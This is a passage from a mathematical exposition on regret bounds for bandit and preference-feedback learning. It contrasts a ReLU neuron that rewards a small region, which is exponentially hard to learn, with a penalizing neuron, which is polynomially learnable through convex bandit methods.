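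Regret here is the sum, over $T$ comparisons, of the average margin by which the best rival would beat the two responses shown, and it is at most $\sqrt{5AT\,\mathrm{Est}}$. With eight responses, a million comparisons and $\mathrm{Est}=100$, the average margin per comparison is at most about 0.063, so the best rival wins at most about 53% of the time on average. The rate is $\sqrt{AT\log|\mathcal{F}|}$ for a finite class and $\sqrt{dAT\log(T/d)}$ for a linear model with $d$ features. If there is only one prompt and nothing links the entries of the matrix, $\mathrm{Est}$ is of order $A^2$ and the rate becomes $\sqrt{A^3T}$, a factor of $A$ above the optimum.

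Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of $\Delta$ produces a margin of $\tanh(\Delta/2)$. If rewards span a range $B$, regret in reward is therefore at most $B/\tanh(B/2)$ times regret in margin. This factor is 2.2 for $B=1$ and about 10 for $B=10$. It replaces the exponential factor $\kappa$, which exceeds 22,000 at $B=10$, because the learner estimates win probabilities directly and does not need to invert the flat part of the sigmoid.

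Posterior sampling is harder to analyze when the feedback compares responses. In Zhang's analysis, the bonus depends on the prompt and the sampled function but not on the response the learner chooses. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) points out that this property fails when each response is judged against another, so the proof has to decouple the bonus as well as the prediction error.

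### Trained networks as the regression method

Inverse gap weighting works with predictions from any source, so a learner can train a reward network on past data and apply the rule to its outputs. Foster and Rakhlin report that the algorithm, SquareCB, is included in the Vowpal Wabbit library and Meta's Pearl library, and that Uber, Adyen and Expedia have documented deployments of it or its weighting rule. This adoption is good evidence that the rule is practical, but it does not establish a regret rate for neural networks.

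If the network's estimation error $\mathrm{Est}$ grows like $T^s$, regret grows like $T^{(1+s)/2}$. In Saha and Krishnamurthy's linear examples, a specialized forecaster has logarithmic error, which gives $\sqrt T$ regret up to logarithms, while online gradient descent has a guaranteed error of order $\sqrt T$, which gives $T^{3/4}$ regret. If the error grows in proportion to $T$, the regret guarantee is vacuous even for two responses. Deb and colleagues' claim for wide networks fails because of this growth in estimation error, not because of its $\sqrt A$ dependence for exploration.

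For a network with bounded weights, an ideal estimator has error of roughly the number of weights times $\ln T$. With eight responses and 10,000 weights, the reward-feedback bound guarantees an average loss of 0.1 after about 130 million rounds. With a billion weights, the number of rounds rises to about 21 trillion. Counting weights probably overstates how much data a trained network needs, but justifying a smaller figure requires a separate argument about the network and its training. The ideal estimator averages over too many networks to be practical, and gradient descent on a single network has no such general guarantee.

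When prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the learner can use ordinary offline training. Foster and Rakhlin describe a variant by Simchi-Levi and Xu that refits the model only when the amount of data has doubled, which is about 20 times in a million rounds. This variant needs a bound on the fitted network's test error instead of a guarantee for arbitrary sequences, and its regret has the same $\sqrt{AT\,\mathrm{Est}}$ form up to logarithmic factors.

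All these results assume that the class contains the true rewards or preferences. Saha and Krishnamurthy argue that dropping this assumption for comparisons would require new techniques, at least for algorithms that rely on an efficient optimization routine. The standard approach estimates the regret of every policy, including poor ones, and collecting that information in a comparison problem itself incurs regret.

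### What a small response set costs

In best-of-eight sampling, a language model generates eight answers and the reward network picks one, so $A=8$. The candidate list can count as part of the prompt. If the language model stays fixed, so does the distribution of lists, and both the DEC bound and the coverability bound apply. If the learner updates the language model during learning, the distribution shifts. The DEC bound still holds because it allows any sequence of prompts, but the coverability argument does not apply directly.

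Regret here is relative to the best of the eight candidates. If the candidates are sampled independently and there are no ties, the best one lies on average at the 89th percentile of the model's responses. With 64 candidates it lies at about the 98th percentile, but the reward-feedback bound requires nine times as many rounds for the same average regret, since $A-1$ rises from 7 to 63. Measuring regret against the best of all possible responses means counting every token sequence as a candidate, so $A$ grows exponentially with response length.

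## A ReLU neuron that rewards one small region

When the learner may play any response instead of choosing from a short list, a single neuron is enough to make every coefficient exponential. Let the responses be all points $\pi$ of the unit ball in $d$ dimensions, with reward

$$f_\theta(\pi)=\max\{\langle\theta,\pi\rangle-b,\,0\}.$$

The learner knows the bias $b$ but not the weight vector $\theta$, whose length is at most 1. If $b=1/2$ and $\theta$ has length 1, the reward is $1/2$ at $\pi=\theta$ and zero at every response more than 60 degrees away from $\theta$. Foster and colleagues prove that the DEC of this class grows exponentially with $d$. The DEC limits how well any algorithm can do, so a better exploration method cannot avoid this growth.

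### How rarely a response hits the cap

Sixty degrees sounds wide, but in high dimensions two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For a fixed unit vector $\pi$ and a direction $\theta$ drawn uniformly from the sphere,

$$\Pr\big(\langle\theta,\pi\rangle>\alpha\big)\le e^{-\alpha^2d/2}.$$

With $\alpha=1/2$ the bound is $e^{-d/8}$, so a fixed response lies in the rewarded cap with probability at most one in 268,000 for $d=100$ and at most one in $5\times10^{21}$ for $d=400$. The exact probability at $d=100$ is even smaller, about one in 20 million.

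A learner may not notice when it tries a response inside the cap. Most of a high-dimensional cap lies near its rim, where the reward is close to zero. At $d=100$, a random response in the cap earns only about 0.014 on average, while the best response earns 0.5. If the learner sees rewards of $+1$ or $-1$ with mean 0.014, it has to repeat the response about 5,000 times before the standard error of its average reward falls to 0.014.

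### The lower bound on the DEC

Foster and colleagues take the neuron with $\theta=0$, which never rewards anything, as the reference model. Observed rewards are $+1$ or $-1$ with mean $f_\theta(\pi)$. The opponent chooses a neuron whose highest reward is some $\varepsilon\le1/2$. The proof then takes four steps:

1. A response outside the cap loses $\varepsilon$. Its observations are fair coin flips under both models, so it yields no evidence.
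2. A response inside the cap yields evidence, but the squared Hellinger distance is at most $3\varepsilon^2/4$.
3. The opponent draws the direction of $\theta$ at random. Whatever distribution the learner has committed to, its response lands in the cap with probability at most $2e^{-d/8}$ (the factor of 2 comes from a two-sided version of the cap bound). The value of the game is therefore at least
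$$\varepsilon-2\varepsilon e^{-d/8}-\tfrac32\gamma\varepsilon^2e^{-d/8}.$$
4. For $d\ge16$, the first two terms add up to at least $\varepsilon/2$. Setting $\varepsilon=\min\{e^{d/8}/(6\gamma),\,1/2\}$ gives
$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma\ \ge\ \min\Big\{\frac{e^{d/8}}{24\gamma},\ \frac18\Big\}.$$

The coefficient is at least $1/8$ for all $\gamma$ up to $e^{d/8}/3$, which is about 89,000 at $d=100$. In this range, giving more weight to information does not help, because the learner has almost no chance of getting any.

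The proof sets $b=1-\varepsilon$, so the bias changes with $\gamma$ once $\gamma$ exceeds $e^{d/8}/3$, although the class is supposed to have one known bias. Fixing $b=1/2$ and giving $\theta$ length $1/2+\varepsilon$ solves this. The highest reward is still $\varepsilon$, a response must still lie within 60 degrees of $\theta$ to have positive reward, and the same calculation still works.

### What the bound means for regret

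Foster and colleagues conclude from the DEC bound that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\min\{e^{\Omega(d)},T\}$ for some $\theta$. The large constants in their general theorem make this bound too weak to be useful at $d=100$, but a direct count gives usable numbers.

Fix $b=1/2$ and draw $\theta$ uniformly from the unit sphere. Until the learner first plays a response in the cap, it sees only fair coin flips, so its choices cannot depend on $\theta$. The probability of a hit within the first $t$ rounds is then at most $te^{-d/8}$. Suppose, generously, that the learner loses nothing from its first hit onwards. Its expected regret is still

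$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}_T]\ \ge\ \frac12\sum_{t=1}^T\big(1-te^{-d/8}\big),$$

which is about $T/4$ when $T=e^{d/8}$. At $d=100$, the learner loses at least 67,000 over 268,000 rounds. At $d=400$, it loses practically the maximum of 500,000 over a million rounds.

The estimation cost is tiny by comparison. Moving $\theta$ by a distance $\alpha$ changes no reward by more than $\alpha$, and $(3/\alpha)^d$ points suffice to cover the unit ball at that distance, so the logarithm of the covering number is at most $d\ln(3/\alpha)$. For $\alpha=0.01$:

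| Dimension $d$ | Estimation cost $d\ln 300$ | Exploration bound $e^{d/8}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 228 | 148 |
| 100 | 570 | 268,000 |
| 400 | 2,282 | $5\times10^{21}$ |

The exploration bound overtakes the estimation term at about 45 dimensions. Inside the cap, the reward is $\langle\theta,\pi\rangle-b$, so the noiseless rewards of $d$ linearly independent responses from the cap determine $\theta$ exactly. Only the search for a first clearly rewarded response takes exponentially many trials. A learner that starts with such a response can explore around it and faces a nearly linear problem.

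### Needle classes

In a needle class, each reward function is positive on one small region and zero elsewhere. Li and colleagues use such a class to prove that the eluder dimension of the neuron is exponential. They choose unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_N$ with no inner product above $1-\varepsilon$ and set the bias to $b=1-\varepsilon$. The neuron with weight vector $u_i$ then gives reward $\varepsilon$ to the response $u_i$ and zero to every other $u_j$. On these $N$ responses, the class has the same structure as Russo and Van Roy's example with a single rewarded response.

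Their packing argument gives $N\ge(1/2\varepsilon)^{d/2}$, which is $10^{50}$ for $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. At $\varepsilon=1/2$ this formula gives only 1, but the cap probability gives a better bound. If there are fewer than $e^{d/8}$ needles, their caps cannot cover the sphere, so there is room for another. At $d=100$ the class therefore contains at least 268,000 needles. The $e^{d/8}$ bound is still very conservative, since in 24 dimensions it gives 20, far fewer than the 196,560 prompts in the earlier two-response example.

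Needles that are 60 degrees apart have overlapping caps, so one response in the overlap can test several needles at once, and counting needles would overstate the difficulty. The DEC proof avoids this problem by averaging over $\theta$, because no response lies in the caps of more than a fraction $e^{-d/8}$ of all directions.

The same construction gives the neuron an exponential star number, a stricter relative of the eluder dimension. The star number matters here because Foster and colleagues bound the DEC by its square divided by $\gamma$, up to logarithms and a small slack term. It requires each function in the list to agree with the truth on all points but its own, while the eluder dimension allows disagreement on later points. This can make it much smaller than the eluder dimension. Li and colleagues point out that threshold functions on $n$ points have an eluder dimension of $n$ but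 a star number of 2. The neuron's star number is still exponential because each needle agrees with the zero function at the centres of all the others.

### The transfer argument

The lower bound on regret holds for every algorithm, so it also constrains coefficients that have nothing to do with the DEC. Suppose that a coefficient $K$ comes with a theorem of the usual kind, under which some algorithm has expected regret of at most

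$$C\,(KL)^{a}\,T^{q},\qquad q<1,$$

where $L$ is the estimation cost and $C$ and $a$ are constants. For the ReLU neuron:

1. The estimation cost $L$ is of order $d$, up to a logarithm.
2. At $T=e^{d/8}$, every algorithm has expected regret of at least about $T/4$.
3. The theorem's bound must be at least as large as the true regret, so $C(KL)^aT^q\ge T/4$. Solving for the coefficient gives
$$K\ \ge\ \frac1L\Big(\frac{T^{1-q}}{4C}\Big)^{1/a},\qquad T=e^{d/8}.$$

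For fixed $a$ and $q$, the right side grows exponentially in $d$. In the most common case, where regret is at most $C\sqrt{KLT}$, the coefficient $K$ is at least $e^{d/8}/(16C^2L)$. With $C=1$ and a covering scale of $1/T$, $L$ is about 20,000 at $d=400$, so $K$ is at least $1.6\times10^{16}$. At $d=100$ the same formula gives only 12. The transfer argument establishes exponential growth but gives weak bounds in moderate dimensions, where a direct calculation works better.

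A coefficient can stay small on this class only if its theorem contains another term that is exponential on the class, rests on an assumption that the class violates, or bounds a different kind of regret. Coverability, for example, is infinite even with a single prompt, because every unit vector is the best response for some $\theta$ and no fixed distribution covers all the candidates.

#### The generalized eluder coefficient

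With one step per round, Zhong and colleagues' regret bound is of order $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{GEC}}\,T\log|\mathcal{H}|}$. It requires a finite hypothesis class, so it does not apply directly to a sphere of directions, but it does apply to a finite random sample of them. If the sample contains a large enough multiple of $d^2e^{d/8}$ directions, then with high probability no response hits more than a fraction $2e^{-d/8}$ of their caps. The direct count then changes only by a factor of 2, and the logarithm of the sample size is of order $d$, so the GEC of the sample must be at least of order $e^{d/8}/d$. Adding hypotheses to a class cannot lower its GEC, so the bound also holds for the full class.

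A separate exploration policy made the GEC small in the cheating-code problem, but it does not help here because each response tests only a tiny fraction of the possible directions. After $t-1$ exploratory plays, the probability that the learner has hit the cap or now recommends a response inside it is at most $t$ times the probability that a single response hits it.

With greedy data collection, the cycling argument from the cheating-code problem gives a sharper bound without a regret theorem. Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere and we cycle through $N$ hypotheses that form a needle class with $b=1/2$. After $k$ cycles, the overestimates add up to $kN/2$ and the sum of past squared errors is about $k^2N/8$. For large $k$, the GEC inequality then holds only if $d_{\mathrm{GEC}}\ge2N$, which is more than 500,000 at $d=100$.

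#### The information ratio

Russo and Van Roy's regret bound is $\sqrt{\Gamma H(a^\star)T}$, where $\Gamma$ is the information ratio and $H(a^\star)$ is the entropy of the best response under the prior. The bound is on regret averaged over the prior, so a lower bound for a single $\theta$ would not contradict it. The direct count gives a lower bound on average regret, because it averages over random directions. The entropy also has to be moderate, or it could account for the large regret by itself. Under a uniform prior on the sphere, the best response is $\theta$ itself and its entropy is infinite, so the bound is infinite too. Under a uniform prior on the finite sample of directions, the entropy is the logarithm of the sample size, which is of order $d$. The theorem then implies that $\Gamma$ is at least of order $e^{d/8}/d$.

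The ratio in the first round is easy to bound directly, and there the entropy does not matter. Whatever response the learner plays, it loses at least $\tfrac12(1-e^{-d/8})$ on average. It gains information only from a hit, which has probability at most $e^{-d/8}$. The divergence between $\pm1$ rewards with mean at most $1/2$ and a fair coin is at most 0.131 nats, so the expected information is at most $0.131\,e^{-d/8}$ nats. Hence

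$$\Gamma_1\ \ge\ \frac{\tfrac14\,(1-e^{-d/8})^2}{0.131\,e^{-d/8}}\ \approx\ 1.9\,e^{d/8},$$

which is about 510,000 at $d=100$. This holds for every strategy. Unlike in the cheating-code problem, information-directed sampling cannot do any better, because no response has a low ratio.

### The dissimilarity dimension

Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation*, propose a measure that considers only responses that are good under some hypothesis. Their *dissimilarity dimension* is the largest $D$ for which there are $D$ pairs of a reward function $f_i$ and a response $a_i$, and a level $c\le\alpha-\varepsilon$, with

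$$f_i(a_i)\ge\alpha\ \text{ for all } i,\qquad |f_j(a_i)-c|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt D}\ \text{ for all } i<j .$$

Each function gives its own response a reward of at least $\alpha$, while every later function gives that response a mediocre reward close to $c$. The dissimilarity dimension therefore ignores disagreements about responses that no hypothesis recommends. Brukhim and colleagues illustrate the benefit with rewards on a circle that are linear near the best response but take arbitrary small values at $N$ points far from it. The eluder dimension of this class is at least $N$, while its dissimilarity dimension is at most 16. For linear rewards in $d$ dimensions, the dissimilarity dimension is at most $4d+3$, which lacks the logarithm that appears in the eluder bound. In general, the dissimilarity dimension is at most nine times the eluder dimension at a slightly smaller scale.

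Needles defeat it all the same, because their difficulty lies in the good responses. At the centres of the other needles, each reward function is exactly zero, so a needle class satisfies the definition with $c=0$. For the neuron with $b=1-\varepsilon$ and $\alpha=\varepsilon$, the proof by Brukhim and colleagues gives

$$\Big(\frac1{2\varepsilon}\Big)^{d/2}\ \le\ D\ \le\ \Big(\frac4{\sqrt\varepsilon}\Big)^{d}.$$

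Their theorem states both as upper bounds, but the proof shows that the first is a lower bound. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the lower bound is $10^{50}$ and the upper bound is about $10^{125}$. Both bounds on $D$ depend on $\varepsilon$ in the same way, but they differ by a factor of about $5.7^d$. The upper bound holds for every $b\le1-\varepsilon$ with $\alpha=1-b$.

For this measure, the transfer argument can give a lower bound far below the true value. Brukhim and colleagues bound regret by $1+12D^{1.25}\sqrt{CT}$, where $C$ bounds the squared error of the learner's fit to past data. At $T=e^{d/8}$, the transfer argument gives a lower bound on $D$ that grows like $e^{d/20}$, up to polynomial factors. With $d=400$ and $C=20{,}000$, the lower bound is about 400,000. At $d=100$ the argument gives no useful bound, although $D$ is at least 268,000 because there are that many needles.

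### Comparisons between unrewarded responses

Preference feedback does not make the search easier. If both responses lie outside the cap, both have reward zero, and under the Bradley–Terry model each wins with probability $1/2$ whatever $\theta$ is. The person's choice is then as uninformative as a noisy reward of zero, and a learner that sees only such pairs cannot tell whether a rewarded region exists.

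Showing two responses per round gives the learner two chances of a hit, so the direct count changes by at most a factor of 2. At $d=100$, the expected regret is still at least about a quarter per comparison over the first 134,000 comparisons. The learner also gets less information from a hit than it does with reward feedback. The best response has reward $1/2$, so it beats an unrewarded one only 62% of the time, and the outcome provides at most 0.030 nats of evidence against a coin flip, compared with 0.131 for the $\pm1$ rewards.

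### What the result depends on

The search is hard only if the learner can choose responses freely in a high-dimensional space. In 10 dimensions, about 6% of directions lie in the cap for $b=1/2$, so random search hits it in about 17 tries on average. With only eight candidates per prompt, the DEC is small for any network, including this neuron, but at $d=400$ all eight will usually get zero reward. If the available responses lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, $k$ replaces $d$ in the search.

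The bias must switch the neuron off almost everywhere. The inner product of two random unit vectors has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, so the fraction of directions with a positive reward depends on how large $b$ is relative to $1/\sqrt d$. With $b=0.1$ and $d=100$, roughly one direction in six has a positive reward. With the same bias and $d=4{,}096$, fewer than one in ten billion does, so even a modest bias can make the rewarded region very hard to find for a learner that uses a language model's features.

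The reward must also be flat outside the cap. If the neuron had a slope of 0.01 instead of zero below its threshold, its reward would be a strictly increasing function of $\langle\theta,\pi\rangle$. The known bound on the eluder dimension would then be 10,000 times the linear one, which is a poor guarantee but still polynomial in $d$, because every response would give a little information about the direction of $\theta$.

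Finally, the learner must start with no idea where $\theta$ points. The theorem by Foster and colleagues concerns the worst $\theta$ for each algorithm, but the averaging in its proof shows that most directions are hard for that algorithm. If the learner instead knows a response within 45 degrees of a unit-length $\theta$, that response already earns at least 0.2 when $b=1/2$, and the learner can improve on it by small steps.

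## A ReLU neuron that penalizes a region

Reversing the sign of the neuron turns an exponentially hard problem into a polynomial one, although the eluder dimension stays the same. Let the reward be

$$f_{\theta,b}(\pi)=1-\max\{\langle\theta,\pi\rangle-b,\,0\},$$

so that the neuron lowers the reward wherever it is active and has no effect elsewhere. If the bias $b$ is known to be zero or more and the responses fill the unit ball, there is nothing to learn, because the origin has no penalty under any $\theta$. To keep the problem interesting, let $b$ be unknown too, with $|b|\le1/2$ and $\theta$ of length at most $1/2$, so that rewards lie in $[0,1]$. When $b$ is negative, the origin has a penalty of $|b|$, and the learner has to find out which way to move. At $b=-1/2$ the neuron is active on the whole ball and the reward is $\tfrac12-\langle\theta,\pi\rangle$. The class therefore contains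 linear rewards and cannot be easier than they are.

The eluder dimension depends only on differences between pairs of functions, and negating both functions changes their difference in the same way as swapping them. Li and colleagues' lower bound of $(R/4\varepsilon)^{d/2}$ therefore still holds, with $R=1/2$. For $d=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is about 93 billion.

### Why mistakes are informative

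Suppose first that rewards have no noise and the learner is optimistic. Let $h(\pi)=\langle\theta,\pi\rangle-b$ be the input of a neuron, with $h^\star$ the true input and $h_t$ the input under the hypothesis of round $t$. If the hypothesis overestimates the reward of the response $a_t$ that it recommends, the true penalty at $a_t$ is positive, so the true neuron is active there. The learner observes the exact penalty, so every later hypothesis that fits this observation must have input $h^\star(a_t)$ at $a_t$.

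Each mistake thus gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns. A new mistake is possible only at a response whose equation does not follow from the earlier ones, so the learner makes at most $d+1$ mistakes. At $d=100$, its total regret is at most 101. For the neuron that rewards a small region, every learner has regret of at least 67,000 over 268,000 rounds, with or without noise.

The argument fails for the rewarding neuron because an overestimate then implies that the hypothesized neuron is active, while the true one may be off. Observing a reward of zero rules out the hypotheses that are active at that response but gives no equation for $\theta$.

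### The generalized eluder coefficient

There seems to be no published bound on the GEC of the penalizing neuron, but we can derive one by adapting the elliptical-potential argument for linear rewards. We fix a scale $\varepsilon\le1$ and let the learner collect data greedily.

1. Rounds with an overestimate below $\varepsilon$ add at most $\varepsilon T$ to the left side of the GEC inequality, which the term $\epsilon T$ on the right side covers. In every other round, the true penalty at $a_t$ is at least $\varepsilon$, so $h^\star(a_t)\ge\varepsilon$.
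2. At such a response, a later hypothesis cannot hide a large error in its input. Let $u\ge\varepsilon$ be the true input and $v$ the input under the hypothesis. If $v\ge0$, the error in the reward equals the error in the input. If $v<0$, the reward is off by $u$ and the input by $u+|v|$, which is at most $u+1$. The error in the reward is therefore at least $\varepsilon/2$ times the error in the input.
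3. The overestimate at $a_t$ is at most the error in the input there. Inputs are linear in $d+1$ features (the response and a constant), so the elliptical potential bounds the sum of overestimates in terms of past squared input errors. Converting these into squared reward errors costs a factor of $4/\varepsilon^2$.

The result is

$$d_{\mathrm{GEC}}(\varepsilon)\le\frac{8(d+1)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\Big(1+\frac{T}{d+1}\Big).$$

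The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from hypotheses in which the neuron is wrongly inactive. If the true penalty is 0.1 and a hypothesis gives the neuron an input of $-0.9$, the predicted penalty is 0. The prediction is then wrong by only 0.1, although the input is wrong by 1.

At $d=400$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound for the penalizing neuron is about 4.7 million after a billion rounds, and it grows only logarithmically in $T$. For the rewarding neuron, a sequence of a billion different needles gives a GEC of at least 40 million at the same scale, and this lower bound grows in proportion to $T$ until $T$ reaches about $10^{21}$.

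With noisy rewards and a confidence set of width $\beta$, an optimistic learner has regret of at most order $\varepsilon T+\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{GEC}}(\varepsilon)\,\beta T}$. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives a bound of order $(d\beta)^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so reaching an average loss of $\eta$ takes about $d\beta/\eta^4$ rounds, which is polynomial but slow. With $d=400$, $\beta=13{,}000$ and $\eta=0.1$, the constants above give roughly $2\times10^{14}$ rounds.

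Foster and Rakhlin remark that a different algorithm can do better on ReLU neurons than the eluder dimension suggests. For a penalizing neuron, optimism already achieves polynomial regret, and the exponential bound comes from a loose analysis. Changing the algorithm can still improve the rate from $T^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt T$, at least on a convex response set.

The GEC calculation holds for a response set of any shape. The set can be a finite list of feature vectors, such as those of the answers a language model can produce, as long as the features are fixed and the penalty is a single neuron.

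### The decision-estimation coefficient on a convex response set

One minus a convex penalty is a concave function, so learning the penalizing neuron is a case of bandit convex optimization, in which a learner minimizes an unknown convex loss from noisy values. Foster and colleagues make this point about the negative ReLU. For concave, 1-Lipschitz rewards in $[0,1]$ on a convex set, they bound the DEC by order $d^4/\gamma$, up to logarithms in $d$, $\gamma$ and the diameter of the set. They adapt the bound from Lattimore's *Improved Regret for Zeroth-Order Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2020), which proves regret of order $d^{2.5}\sqrt T$ even if an adversary changes the loss in every round. The extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in the regret, beyond the $d^2$ implied by the DEC bound, comes from estimating the best response.

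That bound treats the neuron as an arbitrary concave function, although its reward varies in only one direction. A function that depends on $\pi$ only through $\langle\theta,\pi\rangle$ is called a ridge function. *Minimax Regret for Bandit Convex Optimisation of Ridge Functions* (Lattimore, 2021) proves a regret bound of order $d\sqrt T$, up to a logarithm, for convex ridge losses with an unknown direction $\theta$. The function that maps $\langle\theta,\pi\rangle$ to the loss may change from round to round as long as $\theta$ stays fixed.

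Given a guess $\bar f$ of the loss, the proof uses contours of $\bar f$ (after a tiny perturbation) whose heights above its minimum double from one contour to the next. On every contour there is a probability distribution whose standard deviation in each direction is at least $1/(2\sqrt d)$ times the contour's width in that direction. The learner explores by sampling from these distributions.

A fact about convex functions of one variable explains why this works. Let $g$ be convex on $[a,b]$, let $X$ be a random point of the interval, and let $\alpha$ be a level above $g(b)$. Then

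$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(X)-\alpha)^2\big]\ \ge\ \frac{(\alpha-g(b))^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{(b-a)^2}.$$

A convex loss that is much lower than the guess at the edge of a contour must therefore differ from the guess at many other points on the contour. If $X$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the loss at the right edge is 0.3 below $\alpha$, its mean squared difference from $\alpha$ is at least 0.0075. The loss of a rewarding neuron is concave, so it can stay at $\alpha$ until 0.99 and then fall by 0.3. The mean squared difference is then 0.0003, and it shrinks to zero as the kink moves towards the edge.

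In precise terms, there are $M\le2+\log_2(n^2\,\mathrm{diam})$ distributions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ such that for every loss $f$ in the class, at least one $p_k$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_k}[\bar f]-\min f\ \le\ \alpha_n+\sqrt{512\,d\;\mathbb{E}_{p_k}\big[(\bar f-f)^2\big]},$$

where $n$ sets the resolution and the slack $\alpha_n$ is of order $\sqrt d/n$.

Lattimore states no bound on the DEC, but inverse gap weighting gives one if we apply it to the $M$ distributions instead of to individual responses. Let $g_k$ be the gap in expected loss, under the guess, between $p_k$ and the best of the $M$ distributions. The learner picks $p_k$ with probability

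$$q_k=\frac{1}{\lambda+\gamma g_k/(256d)}$$

and draws a response from it. Now take the $p_k$ that satisfies the inequality for the true loss. The square root is at most $256d/(\gamma q_k)$ plus half of the information term in the DEC game. The first of these equals $256d\lambda/\gamma+g_k$, and the gap $g_k$ cancels, just as it did for $A$ separate responses. Adding the cost of exploring the other distributions gives

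$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma\ \le\ \alpha_n+\frac{512\,dM+1}{2\gamma}.$$

With $n=\gamma$, the bound is of order $d\log\gamma/\gamma$. This is optimal up to the logarithm, because the class contains linear rewards. At $d=400$ the bound falls below $1/8$ once $\gamma$ exceeds about 44 million, while the DEC of the rewarding neuron stays above $1/8$ until $\gamma$ is about $10^{21}$.

The total estimation error for one neuron is only about $d$ times a logarithm, so Estimation-to-Decisions has regret of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. Lattimore's own proof uses minimax duality and does not produce an algorithm. The weighting rule is explicit, but finding the contour distributions for a general guess may still take a lot of computation in high dimensions.

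With preference feedback, the learner can compare each exploratory response with the response that has the highest reward under its guess. The same scheme works for reward differences because subtracting the reward of a fixed comparison response from a concave function leaves it concave. As with linear rewards, the sigmoid increases the coefficient by a factor of at most order $\kappa^2$ for guesses within the class.

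### Sums and maxima of several neurons

Concavity survives when several neurons penalize the same response, whether the network adds up their penalties or counts only the largest:

$$1-\sum_j c_j\max\{\langle\theta_j,\pi\rangle-b_j,0\}\ \text{ with } c_j\ge0,\qquad\quad 1-\max_j\,\max\{\langle\theta_j,\pi\rangle-b_j,0\}.$$

If the rewards lie in $[0,1]$ and are 1-Lipschitz, the DEC is at most of order $d^4/\gamma$ up to logarithms, regardless of the number of neurons. More neurons make the network harder to estimate, but the refined regret bound avoids this problem because it depends on the number of possible best responses instead of the number of networks. If one output weight is allowed to have the opposite sign, however, the class can contain the rewarding neuron and become exponentially hard.

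The exponent 4 is probably too large. *Online Newton Method for Bandit Convex Optimisation Extended Abstract* (Fokkema, Van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm whose regret for a fixed loss is between $d^{1.5}\sqrt T$ and $d^{1.75}\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. The exponent of $d$ depends on the geometry of the response set and on how much computation the learner can use. Any regret bound limits the localized DEC, so a bound of $d^{1.5}\sqrt T$ implies a localized DEC of at most order $d^3/\gamma$. If an adversary may change the loss, the algorithm's regret bound rises to $d^{3.5}\sqrt T$. This is a factor of $d$ larger than the 2020 bound, but the 2020 result doesn't provide an efficient algorithm.

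The best known lower bound is only $d\sqrt T$. Lattimore (2024) calls this "a bit miserable" in *Bandit Convex Optimisation* because the proof uses only linear losses, for which $d\sqrt T$ is also achievable. Nobody knows whether general convex losses are harder than linear ones in this respect.

### Posterior sampling for ridge functions

These bounds show that some algorithm does well, but that algorithm may not be posterior sampling. Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Convex Optimisation*, prove that posterior sampling's regret, averaged over the prior, is at most of order $d^{2.5}\sqrt T$ up to logarithms if the loss is an unknown convex, monotone function of a linear score. The penalizing neuron satisfies this condition because $\max\{z-b,0\}$ is convex and nondecreasing in the score $z$. Any sum or maximum of penalizing neurons that share $\theta$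 and differ only in their biases also satisfies it.

Monotonicity excludes a penalty such as $|z-b|$, which lowers the reward if the score is too high or too low. Two neurons with opposite weight vectors can compute this penalty. Bakhtiari and co-authors guessed that monotonicity was unnecessary, and Li (2026) confirms this in *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits*, with a weaker regret bound of order $d^{4.5}\sqrt T$. It relies on an information ratio bound of order $d^8$, compared with $d^4$ in the monotone case, up to logarithms and a small additive slack. Li does not claim that the exponent 8 or the resulting regret bound is optimal.

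The constant in Li's theorem is $73{,}728\sqrt3$. With $d=10$ on the unit ball, the bound drops below the trivial value of $T$ only after about $10^{23}$ rounds. The theorem shows that the regret is polynomial but gives no useful guarantee at realistic horizons.

Li's proof bounds how many losses can have best responses that give almost no information about the other losses. In such a group, each loss is close to the average loss at the best responses of all the others. For convex ridge functions, a group that meets Li's technical conditions has fewer than $3(d+1)^2$ members, and groups of $d(d+1)$ exist. Posterior sampling therefore cannot play exponentially many uninformative responses, whereas it does in a needle class.

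For a single penalizing neuron, the GEC argument gives a second guarantee, which also holds on non-convex response sets. Draw a function $f$ from any distribution, let $a_f$ be its best response, and let $a$ be the best response of an independent draw. If $r^\star$ is the true reward, then averaging over draws instead of summing over rounds gives

$$\mathbb{E}_f\big[f(a_f)-r^\star(a_f)\big]\ \le\ \varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{4(d+1)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{f,a}\big[(f(a)-r^\star(a))^2\big]}.$$

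This bounds Zhang's decoupling coefficient by $4(d+1)/\varepsilon^2$, at the price of an extra loss of $\varepsilon$ per round. Feel-Good Thompson sampling then has regret of order $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$, up to logarithms, for every true neuron. Ordinary posterior sampling has regret of the same order on average over the prior, which is smaller than $d^{2.5}\sqrt T$ until $T$ reaches about $d^8$. The same inequality gives

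$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma\le\tfrac32\Big(\frac{4(d+1)}{\gamma}\Big)^{1/3}$$

on any finite response set. This falls more slowly than $1/\gamma$, so it does not meet the standard for a bounded DEC, but it does rule out exponential difficulty.

### How posterior sampling fails on a maximum of neurons

Bakhtiari and colleagues show that posterior sampling "can fail catastrophically" for general convex losses in high dimensions. In one dimension, its regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. A small example shows how $d$ penalizing neurons can cause such a failure.

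Let the responses be the points of the cube $[-1,1]^d$, and let $v$ be a hidden list of $d$ signs. The reward is

$$r_v(x)=1-\max_{i}\frac{1-v_ix_i}{2}.$$

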